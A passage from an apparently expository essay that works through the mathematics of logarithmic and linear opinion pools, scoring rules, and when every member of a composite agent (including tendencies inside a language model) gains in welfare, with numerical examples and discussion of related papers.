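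Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, found the same identity while studying groups of neural networks. The pool's divergence from the true distribution equals the members' average divergence minus the ambiguity, which is Heskes's name for −ln Z. When members' forecasts are fairly close, the ambiguity depends mainly on how far they diverge from one another. For two equally weighted members, it is about one eighth of the sum of each one's divergence from the other. Here these divergences are 0.311 and 0.226 nats, and an eighth of their sum is again 0.067.

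A composite should not seek out members merely because they disagree. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) splits a group's expected loss into the members' average bias plus their average variance minus their diversity, and notes that changing the models changes all three. If the agent at 0.6 moved to 0.1, the guaranteed gain would rise from 0.067 to 0.511 nats, but the pool's probability would fall to 0.5. If the event then occurred, the pool would score −0.693 instead of −0.241, because the members' average score would fall by more than the gain rose.

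The linear pool's log score is also never below the members' average, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, but the margin varies with the outcome. With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, the linear pool is 0.75, and it gains 0.020 if the event occurs and 0.223 if it doesn't. In the second week at the reservoir, Agents A and B both gave a normal week a probability of 0.32. Their linear pool did too, so it gains nothing if the week is normal, while the logarithmic pool gains 0.45 whatever the outcome.

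In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden consider a forecaster whose client pays by the log score. The forecaster hires the members, pays each one its own log score times its weight, and submits its own forecast. The paper proves that the logarithmic pool is the only submission that maximizes the forecaster's smallest possible profit. The pool earns the same profit on every outcome, so any other forecast Q with a worst case at least as good would have to score at least as well as the pool on every outcome. Someone who believed the pool's probabilities would then lose nothing by reporting Q, which is impossible because the log score is strictly proper.

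The theorem extends to other scoring rules, each of which has its own matching pool. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes and reports p, and let g be the gradient of G. The matching pool is the distribution P that satisfies

$$g(P) = \sum_i \beta_i\, g(P_i).$$

For the log score, each component of g is ln p + 1, so the matching pool averages log-probabilities. Brier's quadratic score is 2P(o) − Σ P(o′)², where the sum runs over all outcomes. Each component of its g is 2p, so the matching pool is the linear pool. With more than two outcomes, a matching pool may not exist for some rules, but one does exist for the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules.

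A pool can lose the guarantee if it is used with the wrong score. Under the quadratic score, the linear pool of two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9, beats the members' average score by 0.045 whether or not the event occurs. The logarithmic pool beats that average by 0.078 if the event occurs but falls below it by 0.066 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgement. Someone who uses the log score treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 as very different, rather than nearly the same as under the quadratic score. The log score therefore seems the better choice for a composite that forecasts rare floods.

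The pool is guaranteed to improve on picking a member at random according to the weights, but not to beat the best member. With two outcomes, the pool's probability lies between the members' probabilities, so some member always outscores it. With three outcomes, the pool can outscore every member, as it does when the second week turns out normal and the pool had given that 0.50. The guarantee also doesn't determine who receives the gain. In the story of the hired forecasters, the members are paid exactly what their own forecasts earn, and the forecaster keeps the profit. But the profit is the same on every outcome, so the forecaster could promise each member a share in advance, and every member would then be certain to be better off.

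Over many forecasts, a composite's average score can also catch up with that of its best member. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the matching pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so the composite can learn them by gradient descent. Its total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than √T over T forecasts, so its average shortfall per forecast shrinks towards zero. The best fixed weights score at least as well as giving all the weight to the best single member. But this result requires a bounded score. It therefore covers the linear pool with the quadratic score but not the logarithmic pool with the log score, because the log score falls without limit as the probability of the actual outcome approaches zero.

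### Welfare from outcomes

Agent B cares about whether the villages flood, and a score for accuracy doesn't measure that. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the expected value of the member's welfare function $W_i$ under two distributions:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[W_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[W_i].$$

The difference is called the welfare gap, and the member benefits if the gap is at least zero. "Welfare" is a formal quantity here, so a positive gap for a tendency inside a language model does not imply that the tendency or the model is sentient or feels better.

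One way to understand the gap is through the ratio $R_i(o) = P(o)/P_i(o)$, which is above one for outcomes that the composite makes more likely than the member did. Since $P = P_i R_i$, the composite's expected welfare is $\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[R_i W_i]$. The ratio has an average of one under $P_i$, because P sums to one. Hence

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[R_i W_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[R_i]\,\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[W_i] = \mathrm{Cov}_{P_i}(W_i, R_i).$$

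A member gains exactly when the composite tends to move probability towards the outcomes that the member values.

If welfare is the logarithm of the member's own probability, the gap has a second form. Writing $\ln P_i$ as $\ln P - \ln(P/P_i)$ and averaging over P gives $-H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i)$, while the member's expected welfare alone is $-H(P_i)$. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

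A member gains if the composite's outcomes are less spread out than the member's own by more than the divergence between the two distributions. In the binary case, where $x_i$ is the member's probability for the event and $x$ is the pool's, Lee and colleagues simplify this gain to $(x - x_i)\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$. Suppose the pool's probability lies between those of two members at 0.6 and 0.9, who both prefer that the event happen. The member at 0.6 gains because the pool makes the event more likely than it would be under that member alone, while the member at 0.9 loses because the pool makes it less likely.

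| Pool compared with the member's own distribution, in nats | Member at 0.6 | Member at 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log score, by the member's beliefs | −0.088 | −0.046 | −0.067 |
| Realised log score if the event occurs | +0.270 | −0.135 | +0.067 |
| Realised log score if it does not occur | −0.626 | +0.761 | +0.067 |
| Welfare gap with log-probability as welfare | +0.075 | −0.250 | −0.087 |

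Each member expects the pool's forecast to be worse than its own, but the pool is certain to score better than the average of the two members' scores. If the pool controls the outcome, one member gains welfare and the other loses it.

The welfare gap uses the same logarithms as a forecasting score, but it compares one forecast across two different worlds. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix a forecaster's skill with how predictable each situation was. The entropy form separates these two effects for the member at 0.6. The pool's outcomes are more predictable than the member's own by 0.154 nats, while the mismatch between the member's probabilities and the pool's lowers its welfare by 0.078. The member's "gain" of 0.075 therefore comes entirely from the pool's outcomes being more predictable.

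The definition also assumes that outcomes will follow the composite's distribution. Suppose Agent B values a flood at −1 and any other outcome at 0. When the first week's pool lowers the probability of a flood from one half to one third, B's welfare gap is +1/6, even though nobody has opened a gate and the rain has not changed. The gap measures a real benefit only if outcomes would follow $P_i$ when the member acts alone and P when the composite acts. Both distributions must therefore be policies, which are rules by which an agent selects outcomes, as with a language model's next-token probabilities.

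Even for policies, the baseline is demanding because it gives the member complete control over the outcome, which members that share one world or one model can't all have. A member with a negative gap may still prefer the composite to whatever would happen if the group broke up. If the alternative to the logarithmic pool is a coin toss for control, the outcomes follow the linear pool, which gives the members at 0.6 and 0.9 welfare gaps of +0.061 and −0.330. Both do better in the logarithmic pool, including the member that would do better still with sole control.

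### Agents that steer away from what they value

Before choosing log-probability as welfare, Lee and colleagues prove that every member can gain if welfare can be any function. Their construction arranges the agents in a circle. With three agents, each assigns probability 0.8 to its own outcome and 0.1 to each of the others, but values only the next agent's outcome. Agent 1 assigns welfare 1 to outcome 2 and 0 to the others, Agent 2 does the same for outcome 3, and Agent 3 for outcome 1.

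Alone, each agent has an expected welfare of 0.1. In the equal-weight logarithmic pool, the product of the three probabilities is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 for every outcome, so each outcome has probability 1/3 and each agent's expected welfare rises to 1/3. The equal-weight linear pool gives the same result, because the average for every outcome is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3. Every agent still gains under either pool with unequal weights, provided all are positive. The construction works for any n ≥ 2 agents, as long as each gives the outcome it wants a probability below 1/n.

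If the distributions in this example are beliefs, nothing is wrong with the agents, but the gain disappears because averaging beliefs doesn't bring about the outcomes they hope for. If the distributions are policies, the agents are odd, because each puts 80% of its effort into an outcome that is worth nothing to it. Each could do much better without the others by changing its own policy. If each agent instead put 0.8 on the outcome it values, it would get 0.8 alone. The pool would still give each outcome one third, so every member would lose about 0.47 by joining.

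The claim that members benefit can be coherent if the agents cannot change their policies. Suppose three cooks share one meal every evening, and each can reliably make only one dish but prefers the next cook's. A cook who always does the cooking gets the dish they want on 10% of evenings. If the cooks draw lots to decide who cooks, each gets it on a third of evenings. The cooks gain because the arrangement gives them access to abilities they lack. A person with a compulsion may also act against their own values and benefit from a group that restrains them. But these cases need a separate account of what the agent values, because its behaviour suggests the wrong values.

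Lee and colleagues call the welfare functions in this construction "artificial", and the example fits poorly with their view that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. Setting $W_i = \ln P_i$ excludes such cases, because a member's most probable outcome is then always its most valued one. It also reverses the result for the three agents, each of which now loses 0.97 nats by joining the same pool.

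A milder version of the problem remains after this change. A member's expected welfare is highest when its favourite outcome is certain, so a positive welfare gap always means that the member fell short of its own maximum when acting alone. The agent that assigns the event probability 0.6 gains 0.075 nats when the pool raises that probability to 0.786, but it would gain 0.162 nats by making the event certain itself.

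One possible reply is that the agent values some variety in its behaviour, which is why it doesn't always choose its favourite outcome. Softmax is in fact the best policy for an agent that maximises expected utility plus entropy. But if entropy is part of what the agent wants, it should be part of its welfare too, and the change in its welfare on joining becomes

$$\Delta_i + H(P) - H(P_i) = -\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i),$$

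which is never positive. On this account, no member can gain from any composite that differs from it. The welfare gap can therefore be positive only for members that are unable to carry out their best policy, or that don't choose it.

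## When every member gains

In a summary for lay readers, Lee and colleagues say that whether a composite can leave every member better off depends on the number of possible outcomes and the type of averaging. In their theorems, a member's welfare is its log-probability. The distributions discussed below are policies.

With this welfare function, each member places one linear condition on the composite. Member i benefits from a composite P if

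$$\sum_o P(o)\,\ln P_i(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_i(o)\,\ln P_i(o).$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number, and the left-hand side is linear in the composite's probabilities. So a flat boundary through $P_i$ separates the composites that benefit member i from those that harm it. A composite benefits everyone if it lies on the beneficial side of every member's boundary. When all members have the same favourite outcome, such a composite always exists, because making that outcome certain gives each member the most it can get. However, a pool forms its composite by averaging its members' beliefs, and the result often lies outside the region where everyone benefits.

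### Two outcomes

With two outcomes, a composite is a single number x, the probability it assigns to one of them. If member i assigns that outcome probability $x_i$, its welfare gap is $(x - x_i)\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$. A member that prefers one outcome therefore benefits exactly when the composite favours that outcome at least as strongly as the member does, which means x must be at least $x_i$ if $x_i$ is above ½ and at most $x_i$ if it is below.

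The logarithmic pool cannot make both members gain when two members disagree. Its log-odds are the weighted average of theirs, so with positive weights it lies strictly between them. If both members favour the same outcome, the pool gives that outcome a lower probability than the more confident member does, and that member loses. This happened with the members at 0.6 and 0.9, whose gaps were +0.075 and −0.250 nats. If the members favour opposite outcomes, both lose. Members at 0.3 and 0.9, for example, have a pool of 0.663 and gaps of −0.307 and −0.522 nats. A member at exactly ½ neither gains nor loses, whatever the pool, but the other member still loses.

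Lee and colleagues prove this for two members and later rely on it for groups of any size. To extend the proof to larger groups, suppose every weight is positive and the members hold at least two different probabilities. The pool then lies strictly between the lowest and highest probabilities. If the highest is above ½, a member that holds it loses, because the pool makes its favourite outcome less likely. If the highest is ½ or below, the lowest is below ½, and a member that holds the lowest loses for the same reason. For example, with equal weights and members at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the pool is 0.760. The first two members gain 0.065 and 0.050, and the third loses 0.309.

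Changing the weights can make the loss small, but cannot remove it unless the member at 0.9 has all the weight. With nine tenths of the weight, that member loses only 0.038, while the member at 0.6 gains 0.115. With all the weight, it loses nothing, and the other member gains 0.122 from a composite it had no influence on. The members' total welfare rises in both cases, so if welfare were transferable, the member at 0.6 could give up part of its gain and leave both better off. The framework has no such transfers, and it is hard to see how one tendency in a network could transfer log-probability to another.

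The impossibility also depends on the weights summing to one. Adding the two members' logits instead of averaging them multiplies their odds, giving 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.931. This is higher than either member's own probability (0.6 and 0.9), and the members gain 0.134 and 0.068. But the same composite is also the equal-weight logarithmic pool of two members with doubled logits, whose probabilities are 0.692 and 0.988. Under that description, the first member gains 0.194 and the second loses 0.249. For a network whose parts add their logits, whether every part benefits can therefore depend on how the analyst scales the parts' logits.

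### The linear pool

For the linear pool, having more outcomes doesn't help. Lee and colleagues take the weighted sum of the members' gaps, which the entropy form of the gap turns into

$$\sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i = \Big[\sum_i \beta_i H(P_i) - H(P)\Big] - \sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

The bracket is negative unless the members are identical. A draw from the linear pool combines the uncertainty within each member's distribution with uncertainty about which member will be selected, so its entropy exceeds the members' average. The divergences being subtracted are never negative, so the whole sum is below zero and at least one member must lose. For the members at 0.6 and 0.9, the average gap under this pool is −0.134.

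Lee and colleagues explain the result by the pool's equivalence to a random dictatorship: if one member's preferences strongly oppose the others', everyone else suffers when the draw selects it. That does happen, but the theorem also covers members that agree on the best outcome, as the members at 0.6 and 0.9 do. A comparison of pairs gives a more general reason. Member i's welfare departs from its baseline only when the draw selects someone else. Add i's change when the draw selects j to j's change when the draw selects i, and the sum is

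$$\sum_o \big(P_j(o) - P_i(o)\big)\big(\ln P_i(o) - \ln P_j(o)\big).$$

For any two different members, the two factors have opposite signs, so the pair loses on balance from taking turns. For example, during the other's turn, the member at 0.6 gains 0.122 but the member at 0.9 loses 0.659.

The argument would also work if welfare were the probability itself, or any other increasing function of it, instead of its logarithm, provided all members used the same function. The second factor would still have the opposite sign. The theorem fails if welfare can be anything, which is why the linear pool could benefit every member in the cyclic example, where each agent favoured one outcome and valued another.

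It can also fail for much less peculiar members. Suppose one agent's policy over three outcomes is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), and it values only the first outcome, at 1. Another agent's policy is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), and it cares only about avoiding the third outcome, which it values at −1. Neither agent values a less probable outcome above a more probable one. Their equal-weight linear pool is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), which raises the first agent's expected welfare from 0.50 to 0.55 and the second's from −0.15 to −0.10. Both gain because one cares about the best case and the other about the worst, and each is better than its partner at achieving what the partner wants. This difference in what they care about would disappear if each agent's welfare were the logarithm of its own probabilities.

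### Three outcomes and the logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool can benefit every member when there are three outcomes. This can happen when two members share a favourite outcome and each sometimes chooses another outcome that the other member almost never chooses.

| | Shared favourite | First member's private outcome | Second member's private outcome | Expected welfare of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
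| First member alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| Second member alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.561 |

The square roots of the products are 0.899, 0.01 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.919, gives the logarithmic pool. Each member gains 0.129 nats from this pool and loses 0.228 nats from the linear pool.

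Each member gains because the other makes its private outcome less likely. On its own, the first member chooses its private outcome a tenth of the time, but values it at only ln 0.1 = −2.30, against −0.11 for the favourite. The pool moves nearly nine tenths of this probability to the favourite, a gain of 0.196 for the member. It also raises the probability of the second member's private outcome from 0.001 to 0.011, a loss of 0.067 because the first member values that outcome at −6.91. The linear pool instead leaves the favourite's probability at 0.899 and moves half the probability of each member's private outcome to the other's, which the member values much less.

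This example is a case of the construction in Lee and colleagues' proof. For n members there are n + 1 outcomes, one shared and n private. Each member gives its own private outcome a small probability ε, every other member's private outcome $\varepsilon^{n+1}$, and the shared outcome the rest. The table uses n = 2 and ε = 0.1. With equal weights, the pool's probability for each private outcome is of order $\varepsilon^n$, so pooling removes nearly all of the members' uncertainty. The fall in entropy is of order ε ln(1/ε), while the divergence between the pool and a member is of order ε. Since ln(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the fall in entropy eventually exceeds the divergence, and every gap is positive.

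For two members, the gain is 0.044 at ε = 0.01 and 0.038 at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.25 each member loses 0.029. Mutual suppression also has to be strong. If each member in the table gave the other's private outcome a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and lowered the favourite's probability to compensate, the gain would fall from 0.129 to 0.042.

The theorem's formal statement covers any number of members and any outcome space with at least three outcomes, but the construction needs one more outcome than there are members. Copying members extends the result to cases with fewer outcomes. For example, pooling two copies of the first member with one of the second, each with a weight of one third, gives each copy a gain of 0.141 and the second member a gain of 0.057. The welfare gap changes continuously with the members' probabilities, so slightly different versions of the copies would gain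 too. Every member still gains when there are extra outcomes, provided all members give those outcomes a small enough probability.

Lee and colleagues also prove that every member can benefit under any weights, as long as no member has all of the weight. But they fix the weights first and then choose members to suit them. The members in the table both still benefit when the weights are moderately unequal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the member with less weight gains 0.033, but with 0.8 and 0.2 it loses 0.067, because its partner's private outcome is then too likely, at 0.042. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the construction works only if ε is below about 0.004, so the members have to be almost deterministic.

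The three-outcome theorem thus proves that suitable groups exist, but not that most groups are suitable. The entropy form of the gap implies that a composite that benefits all its members must be more predictable than every member whose beliefs differ from its own.

At the other extreme, Lee and colleagues prove that no member gains from a composite that gives every outcome the same probability. If U is that uniform distribution, member i's gap is $-\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,U) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_i)$, which is negative unless $P_i$ is also uniform. The pool in the first week at the reservoir was uniform, so if the three agents' rows were policies, each agent would lose 0.116 by joining.

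Members can all gain even if their favourite outcomes differ, but they need outcomes that they all rate nearly as highly as their favourites. Members with the policies (0.4, 0.399, 0.2, 0.001) and (0.399, 0.4, 0.001, 0.2) have different favourites, but each gains 0.030 from their equal-weight logarithmic pool. The pool raises the probability of each of the first two outcomes to 0.483 and leaves the other two with very little.

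Whether every member gains also depends on how the analyst groups the outcomes. Suppose the analyst merges the two private outcomes in the table into one, "anything but the favourite". Both members then have the distribution (0.899, 0.101), so their pool has it too, and the gain of 0.129 disappears even though neither member's behaviour has changed. The binary theorem therefore has little bearing on a language model choosing among thousands of tokens, but it applies as soon as the analysis sorts the model's outputs into two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

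### Members that no weights can reconcile

Some groups of members cannot all benefit, whatever the weights. Suppose one member has the policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The first member values the second and third outcomes equally, so its welfare depends only on the probability the composite gives the first outcome. It benefits only if that probability is at least 0.8. Likewise, the second member benefits only if the second outcome has a probability of at least 0.8. These two probabilities would add up to at least 1.6, so no composite can meet both conditions, whether it comes from a pool or some other procedure.

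The equal-weight logarithmic pool is (0.425, 0.425, 0.150), and each member loses 0.780 under it. Under the linear pool, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), each loses 0.728. The logarithmic pool is worse for both members because it gives more probability to the third outcome, which neither wants. A pair like this would do better by tossing a coin for control than by using the logarithmic pool.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues concerns a family of such members. There are n members and n outcomes, and member i gives outcome i a probability of 1 − ε and splits ε equally among the rest. Their proof again uses the weighted sum of the gaps. As ε approaches zero, each member gives almost no probability to any outcome except its own, so the geometric averages shrink and ln Z falls towards minus infinity. The members' entropies go to zero, so they can't offset this fall. The sum becomes negative, which means at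 least one member must lose.

That proof assumes every weight is at least some fixed minimum, because the members do not effectively veto one another if one has nearly all the weight. A stronger result holds without this assumption. Each member needs its own outcome to have a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is below ½, two such probabilities would add up to more than 1, so at most one member can get what it needs and all the others lose, under any weights and any rule.

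Conflict can be less obvious than it is in this family. In the second week at the reservoir, Agents A and B both gave a normal week 0.32, and their logarithmic pool made it the most likely outcome at 0.50. When the distributions are read as policies, each agent loses 0.71 nats under the pool, even though it looks like a successful compromise on an outcome that both rank second. No other composite would satisfy both agents either. Their welfare adds up to −3.67 for a dry week, −2.28 for a normal one and −3.67 for a flood, so no composite can give them an expected total above −2.28. They would need at least −1.56 to match what they expect when each has sole control.

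Lee and colleagues conclude that some agents can never form a composite that benefits them all. This is true under their definition, which measures each agent's benefit against having sole control, but such agents may still be better off with an agreement than without one.

### What a member could do without partners

The members in the three-outcome example gain by joining, but the comparison assumes that a member acting alone keeps sampling from its original distribution, when it could do better. Suppose the first member squares its probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Its policy changes from (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) to about (0.988, 0.012, 0.000001). Its expected welfare, still measured by its original log-probabilities, rises from −0.333 to −0.133, which is better than the −0.204 it got from the pool. If it always chose its favourite outcome, it would get −0.106, which no composite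 can exceed.

| What the first member does | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Samples from its own distribution | −0.333 |
| Joins the logarithmic pool | −0.204 |
| Squares its own probabilities | −0.133 |
| Always chooses its favourite | −0.106 |

A proof by Lee and colleagues, which they use for a different purpose, shows that this option is open to nearly every member. Let $P_t$ be the distribution that results from raising a member's probabilities to the power t and rescaling. The rate at which the member's expected welfare changes with t is

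$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\ln P_i] = \mathrm{Var}_{P_t}(\ln P_i).$$

This variance is positive unless the member gives every outcome the same probability, so any other member gains by sharpening its own policy even slightly. In the example, a power of about 1.4 already matches what the pool provides. For a language model, sharpening means lowering the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Squaring the probabilities halves the temperature, and a power of 1.4 lowers it from 1 to about 0.7.

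This weakens the idea that the members benefit from cooperating. The second member does not tell the first anything new about what is good for it, since the first member's own distribution already ranks its private outcome far below the favourite. The second member also provides no ability that the first lacks, at least in the formal model. It only pushes the first towards the favourite, which the first could have done itself without accepting a 1.1% chance of its partner's private outcome.

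The best reply is that a member may be unable to sharpen its policy. Developers commonly run trained language models by sampling, and a tendency inside one network has no temperature of its own, because the sampler acts on the logits of the whole network after all the tendencies have combined. It then makes sense to compare what the tendency's distribution would produce at the ordinary temperature with what the whole network produces at the same temperature.

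This reply is partly right, because the pool can keep an advantage over a member when both have the same temperature. If an operator halves the composite's temperature in the example, its policy puts a probability of about 0.9998 on the favourite and 0.0001 on each private outcome. The first member's expected welfare is then −0.108, compared with −0.133 alone at that temperature. The advantage falls from 0.129 to 0.026. It approaches zero as the temperature does, because the probability of the favourite approaches 1 under both policies.

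For separate AI systems, though, it is hard to believe that an operator could combine their logits but not adjust the temperature of one of them, since access to the logits allows both and the adjustment needs only one model. The limitation is more plausible for subagents, but subagents don't choose whether to join, so the gain cannot explain why they would form or stay in a composite. The gain describes how the network's output compares with that of its parts.

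### Measuring the gap in trained networks

The criterion can be tested on ordinary networks to see whether it picks out anything in practice. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor applied it to the architectural components of the trained language models Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured the gap for single components, for groups made by dividing the components at random, and for groups found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. They call a division feasible when every group's gap is at least zero, which corresponds to unanimous benefit without requiring any member to gain strictly.

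Random divisions were readily feasible in Llama and rarely feasible in Pythia. In Gemma, none were feasible under any of the three reference schemes tested with them. The genetic algorithm found a feasible division in all but one of the conditions with trained models. This is weaker evidence about any particular group, because a search through a very large number of possible divisions can find one that passes even if most fail. The random divisions are better evidence of how common unanimous benefit is, which appears to depend heavily on the model.

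Ren and colleagues also ran the test on networks with scrambled parameters, keeping the spread of values in each block of parameters the same. Feasibility collapsed in every condition, both for random divisions and for the search. So the genetic algorithm cannot find a feasible division in just any network of the right shape, and training must have produced whatever the gap detects. One possible explanation is simply that scrambling made the networks' output nearly uniform, which would leave almost no room for gains because no member benefits from a uniform composite. A control with scrambled parameters but output as concentrated as the trained network's would help separate this effect from more specific structure in its parameters.

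The measurements were stable when recomputed on held-out data. Whether they carried over from one body of text to another depended on the model and how finely the researchers had divided it. A stable tendency with its own goals should presumably show up in more than one kind of text, so failures to transfer count against treating the groups as subagents. Ren and colleagues use the gap to measure learned structure and leave open whether it reflects subagents, coherence in the output distribution, or some broader kind of coherence among the parts. Two of the three researchers also developed the original theory, so their caution about this interpretation carries some weight, but the study is not an independent test of the theory.

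## Splitting members into smaller agents

Ren and colleagues had to decide how finely to divide each network before they could ask whether its parts benefited. The definition of a composite doesn't settle this, because any member may itself be a composite. Agent A at the reservoir, for example, could consist of one program that predicts rain and another that predicts electricity prices. Ngo wanted a theory that applies at every scale, and such a theory has to explain how a benefit to Agent A relates to benefits for the two programs.

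Lee and colleagues want splitting to satisfy two conditions. Pooling the parts should give back the original member, and if everyone in a group benefits, everyone should still benefit after a member splits. They prove that the first condition can always be met and that the second can fail. They give the example of a person with drives to eat, sleep and play, who may fit well into a productive group even though the drive to eat does not.

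### Splits that leave the pool unchanged

Suppose several parts, $P_{1,1}, \dots, P_{1,m}$, replace member 1, and their weights add up to the member's old weight, $\beta_1$. Let $\alpha_j$ be part j's share of that weight. The split is *compatible* if the parts' own logarithmic pool is the original member:

$$P_1(o) \propto \prod_j P_{1,j}(o)^{\alpha_j}.$$

A compatible split never changes the composite. Part j enters the larger pool with exponent $\beta_1\alpha_j$, and

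$$\prod_j P_{1,j}(o)^{\beta_1\alpha_j} = \Big(\prod_j P_{1,j}(o)^{\alpha_j}\Big)^{\beta_1} \propto P_1(o)^{\beta_1},$$

which is exactly what member 1 contributed before.

A group can therefore pool its beliefs in stages. Suppose Agents A and B first form a composite with equal weights, and that composite then pools with Agent C, where the composite gets two thirds of the weight and C gets one third. The result is the same as pooling all three agents equally.

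The simplest compatible split replaces a member with identical clones that divide its weight among themselves. The pool stays the same, and each clone has the same welfare gap as the original, so the split creates no losers in a group that had none. The clones must divide the weight because otherwise a member could gain influence by copying itself.

### Gains at one level and losses at another

When the parts differ, their welfare can differ too. In the earlier three-outcome example, a member with the policy (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) gained 0.129 nats from the logarithmic pool. One way to split this member into two equally weighted halves is to divide the first probability by 20 in one half, multiply it by 20 in the other, and rescale both.

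| | Shared favourite | First private outcome | Second private outcome | Welfare gap in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original member | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | +0.129 |
| Doubtful half | 0.308 | 0.685 | 0.007 | −0.55 |
| Confident half | 0.994 | 0.0055 | 0.00006 | −0.13 |
| Composite | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | |

The factors of 20 cancel when the halves pool, so the original member and the composite are unchanged, but both halves lose. The doubtful half now prefers the private outcome, which the composite nearly eliminates. The confident half prefers the shared favourite but was already surer of getting it than the composite is.

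Lee and colleagues prove that any member of any composite can be split this way. They take an outcome o that the composite produces with some positive probability P(o), and lower one part's probability q for it toward zero while another part compensates. The part's expected welfare under the composite includes the term P(o) ln q, which falls without limit. Its expected welfare on its own is never below −ln m, where m is the number of outcomes. The part therefore eventually does worse under the composite than on its own, by as much as we like. Any finding that every member gains thus depends on the level at which the analyst stopped dividing.

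Milder splits are safer. With a factor of 2 instead of 20, both halves gain, the doubtful half by 0.201 and the confident half by 0.043. If a member gains, parts close enough to it will also gain, because the welfare gap changes continuously.

Lee and colleagues leave the conditions under which benefit survives a split to future work, but a simple identity answers the question for the average part. Write $\Delta_{1,j}(Q)$ for part j's welfare gap when outcomes follow Q. Moving from the original member's policy to the composite's changes part j's expected welfare by $\sum_o (P(o)-P_1(o))\ln P_{1,j}(o)$. The parts' weighted average log-probability equals $\ln P_1$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels, which leaves

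$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta_{1,j}(P) = \Delta_1(P) + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta_{1,j}(P_1).$$

The parts' average gain in the large composite is the original member's gain plus their average gain from forming that member. In the table, the halves lose 0.47 on average by forming the original member, and the member gains 0.129 in the composite, so the halves lose 0.34 on average in the composite. If forming the member had benefited its parts on average, the member's gain would have added to theirs.

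The identity also allows the opposite conflict, in which the parts gain and the whole they form loses. Take the composite in the table, (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), whose two members each gained 0.129 by forming it. Pooling it equally with a newcomer whose policy is (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) gives (0.967, 0.017, 0.017). The old composite loses 0.051, because the new one gives its favourite outcome a lower probability. But its two members still gain 0.078 each compared with acting alone, and the newcomer gains 0.062. Everyone therefore benefits if we count the three individual agents, but not if we count the old composite as a single member. Kulveit wanted a theory that could describe conflict between levels. The welfare gap can do so, but it gives no reason to prefer the result at one level over the result at another.

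### Small changes to a composite

Lee and colleagues call a distribution strictly unanimously decomposable if it is the logarithmic pool of at least two members, each of which has positive weight and strictly gains. In their openness theorem, they prove that every distribution sufficiently close to one with this property also has it.

The proof uses the same algebra as external Bayesianity. It moves the composite from P to a nearby P′ by multiplying every member's probability for each outcome by P′(o)/P(o) and rescaling. Because the weights sum to one, the new members' pool is P′. If the change is small, the members' gaps change only slightly and stay positive. For example, a composite that assigns (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) is the equal-weight pool of (0.761, 0.238, 0.001) and (0.903, 0.003, 0.094), and these members gain 0.179 and 0.033. The theorem gives no bound on how large the change can be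 before a gap stops being positive, and the members that gain after the change have slightly different probabilities from the original members.

A second result is meant to rule out a trivial way to build composites that benefit every member. Someone could copy any distribution several times and perturb the copies slightly, so that pooling them still gives the original. Exact copies gain nothing. Lee and colleagues claim in their main text that slightly perturbed copies cannot all strictly gain either, but the theorem in their appendix has a condition that the main text omits.

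Write each near-copy as $P_i(o) \propto P(o)\,e^{\varepsilon h_i(o)}$, where $h_i$ is the direction of the perturbation and ε its size. The weighted average of the $h_i$ must be zero for the pool to remain P. For small ε, the welfare gap is approximately

$$\Delta_i \approx -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}_P(h_i, \ln P).$$

The weighted average of these terms is also zero, so if one member has a positive term, another must have a negative one, and the member with the negative term loses once ε is small enough. The argument requires at least one nonzero covariance, which the theorem explicitly assumes.

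The assumption matters, as an example with two equally weighted members shows. Their pool is (0.9782, 0.0109, 0.0109). One member's policy comes from raising the pool's log-probability for the second outcome by 0.1, lowering it for the third by 0.1, and rescaling. The other member's policy comes from the reverse changes. The policies are about (0.9781, 0.0120, 0.0099) and (0.9781, 0.0099, 0.0120), and direct calculation gives each member a gain of 0.00026 nats. The gains stay strictly positive as the changes in log-probability shrink. The theorem doesn't apply here because the second and third outcomes are equally probable in the pool, which makes both covariances zero. The formal statement is correct, but the claim in the main text is too broad.

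Both members gain because they disagree only about rare outcomes. When the first-order terms vanish, the second-order terms determine whether a member gains or loses. For two equally likely outcomes perturbed in opposite directions, these terms are positive if each outcome's log-probability is more than 2 nats below the composite's average log-probability. Here each outcome's log-probability is −4.52, and the average is −0.12.

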